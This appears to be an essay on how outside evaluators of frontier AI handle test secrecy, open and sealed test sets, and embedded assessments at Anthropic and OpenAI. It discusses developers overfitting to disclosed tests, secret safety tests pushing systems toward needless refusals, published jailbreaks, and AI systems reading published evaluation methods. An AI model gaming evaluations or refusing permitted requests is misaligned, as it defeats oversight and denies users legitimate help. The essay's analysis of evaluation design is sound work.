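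The evaluator can also choose whether to warn the developer before a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists periodic assessments, assessments that follow particular events, and unannounced ones. Developers can prepare less for an unannounced assessment, so it should show their usual practice more accurately.

After another round, the developer knows whether its last fix worked, but it also knows more about what the evaluator tests, even if every item is new.

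Engineers can't learn from the failures a sealed test finds. Keeping a test sealed also takes some care, because evaluators often send the test items to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer may keep a copy unless it has agreed not to. For some outside tests, OpenAI has agreed to "zero-data retention", which means it doesn't store what testers send or what the model replies.

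### How secrecy can broaden a developer's work

Secrecy protects a test, but it can also change what developers work on. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator who wants AI systems to do well on every task that matters but has tests for only some of them. The developer wants the highest possible score and may know about tasks the evaluator has overlooked.

If the evaluator publishes its tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything the tests don't cover. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best result for society if the evaluator has overlooked something. They propose instead that the evaluator keep its tests private and draw from them at random after the developer has settled on a system.

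Suppose an AI system should refuse to help with bioweapons, cyberattacks and fraud, but the evaluator has no tests for fraud. A developer who knows this will ignore fraud, but one who doesn't, and thinks all three subjects are equally likely to be tested, will work on all three. By keeping secret which subjects it tests, the evaluator gets some protection against fraud without being able to test for it.

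This stops working once the developer has seen enough rounds. Suppose the evaluator tests one subject per round. If fraud really had a one-in-three chance of coming up each time, the probability of it not coming up in ten rounds would be (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or 1.7%. After ten rounds without it, the developer can be fairly sure that the evaluator isn't testing for fraud.

Truong and colleagues also derive a general limit on how much society can lose as the developer learns what the evaluator tests. The limit is proportional to

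m / (m + N),

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number that matter. Suppose 400 tasks matter. An evaluator who reveals four per round has revealed 40 after ten rounds, and the limit stands at 40/440, or 9% of its highest possible value. With 32 per round it stands at 320/720, or 44%. But a score based on four tasks is much noisier: its random error is nearly three times as large as with 32.

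An evaluator can slow this loss by adding tests for what it has missed, which it can learn from sources such as users' complaints or incident reports. Truong and colleagues simulated this using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions. They estimated eight underlying skills, then modeled an evaluator whose tests covered only four. The harm from narrow training kept growing across 200 rounds if the evaluator never updated its tests, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With updates, the harm declined after an initial rise.

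The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do both by default. Updating is slow partly because adding a test takes work. The HELM benchmark added only about 20 tests in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

The model represents the harms of disclosure better than its benefits. The limit above applies to a developer that already knows every task that matters, so disclosing a failure can't alert it to a weakness it had missed. Real red-teamers often alert developers to such weaknesses. Secrecy broadens a developer's work only if the developer believes the evaluator might test for more than it actually does. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator knows very little can keep ignoring fraud.

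### How secrecy can make people too cautious

Bank regulators also have to decide how much to reveal about their tests. In a stress test, a regulator uses a model to estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and may restrict a bank that would be left with too little capital. Leitner and Williams asked in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) whether regulators should reveal their models. Banks that know the model can buy risky assets whose losses it underestimates, but keeping it secret may lead banks to turn down investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing the test.

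The following numbers are invented, but they show how this happens. A useful loan earns a bank 3 if the bank passes the test and costs it 10 if the loan makes it fail. The bank can't see the model and thinks there is a 30% chance of failing. It can expect

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9,

so it doesn't lend. If the regulator makes the test easier and the chance of failing drops to 10%, the bank can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, and it lends.

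An easier test restores useful lending without revealing the model, but it also lets through more of the dangerous assets. Leitner and Williams found that revealing part of the model can be better than keeping it all secret, for example when banks are strongly inclined to take risks or when a shortage of capital would not be too costly.

So uncertainty encourages the developer that Truong and colleagues describe to do more, but encourages a bank to do less. The size of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. The developer only loses some points for a weakness, so it does best by being fairly good at everything. A bank that fails may face restrictions on its whole business, so it does best by avoiding anything that might cause a failure.

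A developer that must pass a secret safety test before releasing its system is in a position more like the bank's. It might drop a useful feature or train the system to refuse anything that sounds faintly dangerous. An evaluator can reduce this caution by publishing the pass mark and the rules for what counts as a failure, while keeping the test items secret. It can also count needless refusals as failures.

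### A schedule with 600 open and 200 sealed scenarios

As an example of how these choices fit together, suppose an evaluator has 800 test scenarios from the same source and randomly assigns 600 to an open set and 200 to a sealed one. The system fails 30% of the scenarios in each. The evaluator sends the developer full transcripts of the 180 failures from the open set, with a diagnosis where possible, and nothing from the sealed set. The developer repairs the system, and the evaluator runs both sets again.

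| | Open set | Sealed set |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 600 | 200 |
| Failures before repair | 180 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Failures after repair | 18 (3%) | 24 (12%) |
| Improvement | 27 points | 18 points |

The developer has never seen the sealed scenarios, so the 18-point improvement there is the part of the 27-point gain that carried over to new cases. The other 9 points appear only on the open set. To check whether chance could explain that gap, the evaluator calculates its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary with a different random choice of scenarios:

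√(0.03 × 0.97 / 600 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points.

The gap is almost four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 14 points. Some of the repair was specific to the disclosed scenarios, but most of it carried over to new ones. Our best estimate is that the system now fails on 12% of new scenarios of this kind, give or take about 4.5 points, compared with the 3% we would have estimated from the open set alone.

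The evaluator can safely send the developer the 18 remaining open failures, since those scenarios are already open. It should give the 12% figure to whoever decides on the release, and can publish it. The engineers would also benefit from the figure, which shows that their repair was too narrow and that fixing the last 18 open failures one by one won't solve the problem. The evaluator should withhold the 24 sealed failures for now, because disclosing them would spoil the sealed set as a measure of later repairs.

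Once the engineers use the 12% figure to decide what to do next, the sealed set becomes part of the development process. Revealing one figure does little damage, but the damage grows as the evaluator reveals more. Suppose the engineers try ten more repairs, none of which changes the true failure rate of 12%, and the evaluator tells them how each one did on the sealed set. If the chance errors in the ten results are independent, the lowest of the measured failure rates will be about 8.5% on average. The Ladder and the reusable holdout could limit this error, but with 200 scenarios their guarantees would be very weak.

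Replacing the sealed set is simpler. The evaluator moves the old sealed scenarios into the open set, so the engineers can study the 24 failures, and seals 200 new scenarios. It then tests both the original system and the repaired one on the new set. Because both versions face the same scenarios, the comparison is fair even if the new set is harder.

Each further round requires another 200 scenarios, so a schedule with four sealed tests needs 1,400 in all. An evaluator with only 200 to seal could divide them into two sets of 100 and use one after the other, but this would raise the standard error of a 12% failure rate from 2.3 to 3.2 percentage points. However many sets there are, the evaluator should save one for the version the developer intends to release.

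At least some of the replacements should come from testers using other methods, so that the schedule also covers unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators and developers settle many of these questions by contract. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required its written approval before publication and treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company.

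In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In November, OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Charnock and colleagues propose more access than either company has given.

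| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors | Charnock and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | Six METR staff have employee-like access | Each assessor sees what its own project needs | Evaluators see what employees in similar roles see |
| For how long | An ongoing arrangement | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Continuously |
| Who may publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports | Evaluators, at least once a quarter |
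| What the company may redact | Some sensitive information | Confidential information | Sensitive information, narrowly defined |
| What readers learn about redactions | Whether they affected METR's conclusions | How they affected the conclusions | Whether they matter to the conclusions |

OpenAI's arrangements differ between assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire may still help OpenAI fix safety problems, but it would not be an independent check on those fixes.

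Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce cannot publish results about such models. It will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the engineering teams will see even the unpublished results.

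Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding just because it makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

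OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say these terms fall well short. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

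Von Arx's objection matters because employees can point out problems that an evaluator wouldn't think to look for. An evaluator who must request each document or interview has to know what to request. Charnock and colleagues would shift the burden to the developer, which would have to grant each request unless it had a specific reason to refuse and gave the evaluator that reason.

An evaluator working inside a company may learn much more about how it works but find it harder to keep a sealed test hidden from it. Transluce, for example, may run some of its own evaluations, but it will run them on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides.

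Access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

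By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where indicated. The subjects were different, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic had become more secretive. Details of how a company speeds up its research may be more valuable to competitors than details of how its AI agents misbehave.

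Redaction did not prevent METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers would have had less reason to expect such a statement if a contract had required Anthropic's approval.

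### Full publication or secrecy

Supporters of full publication can point to METR's redacted evidence. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. Other experts could help most in such cases, but they can't examine the evidence and have to trust the judgement of the few people who could.

Publication also gives developers a reason to act. A company can put off responding to a private warning indefinitely, but customers, journalists and regulators can ask what it has done about a public one. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators list the recommendations a developer has not yet followed, and that the developer publish its plan for responding. Other developers could then check whether their own systems have the same weaknesses.

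Keeping a test secret can also hide its flaws. OpenAI discovered the faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified by auditing problems it could read. If those problems had been secret, developers might have spent months trying to satisfy checks that rejected correct answers. Truong and colleagues, who favour private benchmarks, accept that these can make evaluators harder to audit and less accountable to the public.

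One reason for secrecy is that anyone can use a published, working jailbreak until the developer fixes it, and it may still work on other companies' systems after that. Anthropic also says that some of its information is commercially sensitive, and described its redactions to METR's assessment as a way to avoid accelerating other developers. That is a safety concern if faster competition leaves less time for testing. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

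Evaluators may also see less if they have to publish everything, and their unredacted reports could then contain much less evidence. A company that lets evaluators read its training records on the understanding that some details stay private might refuse if they had to publish those details. Employees might be less frank too.

After the Hugging Face incident, an evaluator that publishes its methods in full has to assume that the AI systems it tests will read them.

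Publishing different things at different times can settle much of this conflict. As soon as the report is ready, an evaluator can publish its verdict, the number of tests and the general method, and disclose any redactions that mattered. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around specific safety claims by the developer, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. Readers would know which claims had held up, even if they couldn't see all the evidence. Details of an attack can wait until the developer has repaired the system. OpenAI asks for time to do this in its principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The evaluator should set a deadline, or the developer could delay publication by never finishing the repair. The evaluator can publish sealed tests when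 it retires them, so that others can check the marking.

Commercial secrets are harder to handle because they can stay valuable for years. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists an arrangement in which a company promises in advance to reproduce an independent report without redactions. That would prevent selective editing, but evaluators might then have to omit the secrets from their report. If the company can make redactions, someone who is neither the developer nor the evaluator needs to see the full version, as OpenAI's board committee will for Transluce's findings. Charnock and colleagues would also send particularly serious concerns to a government body if a company's own oversight had failed to deal with them. A government body would be more independent than a board committee, but companies may be less willing to open their records to evaluators who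 can report to it.
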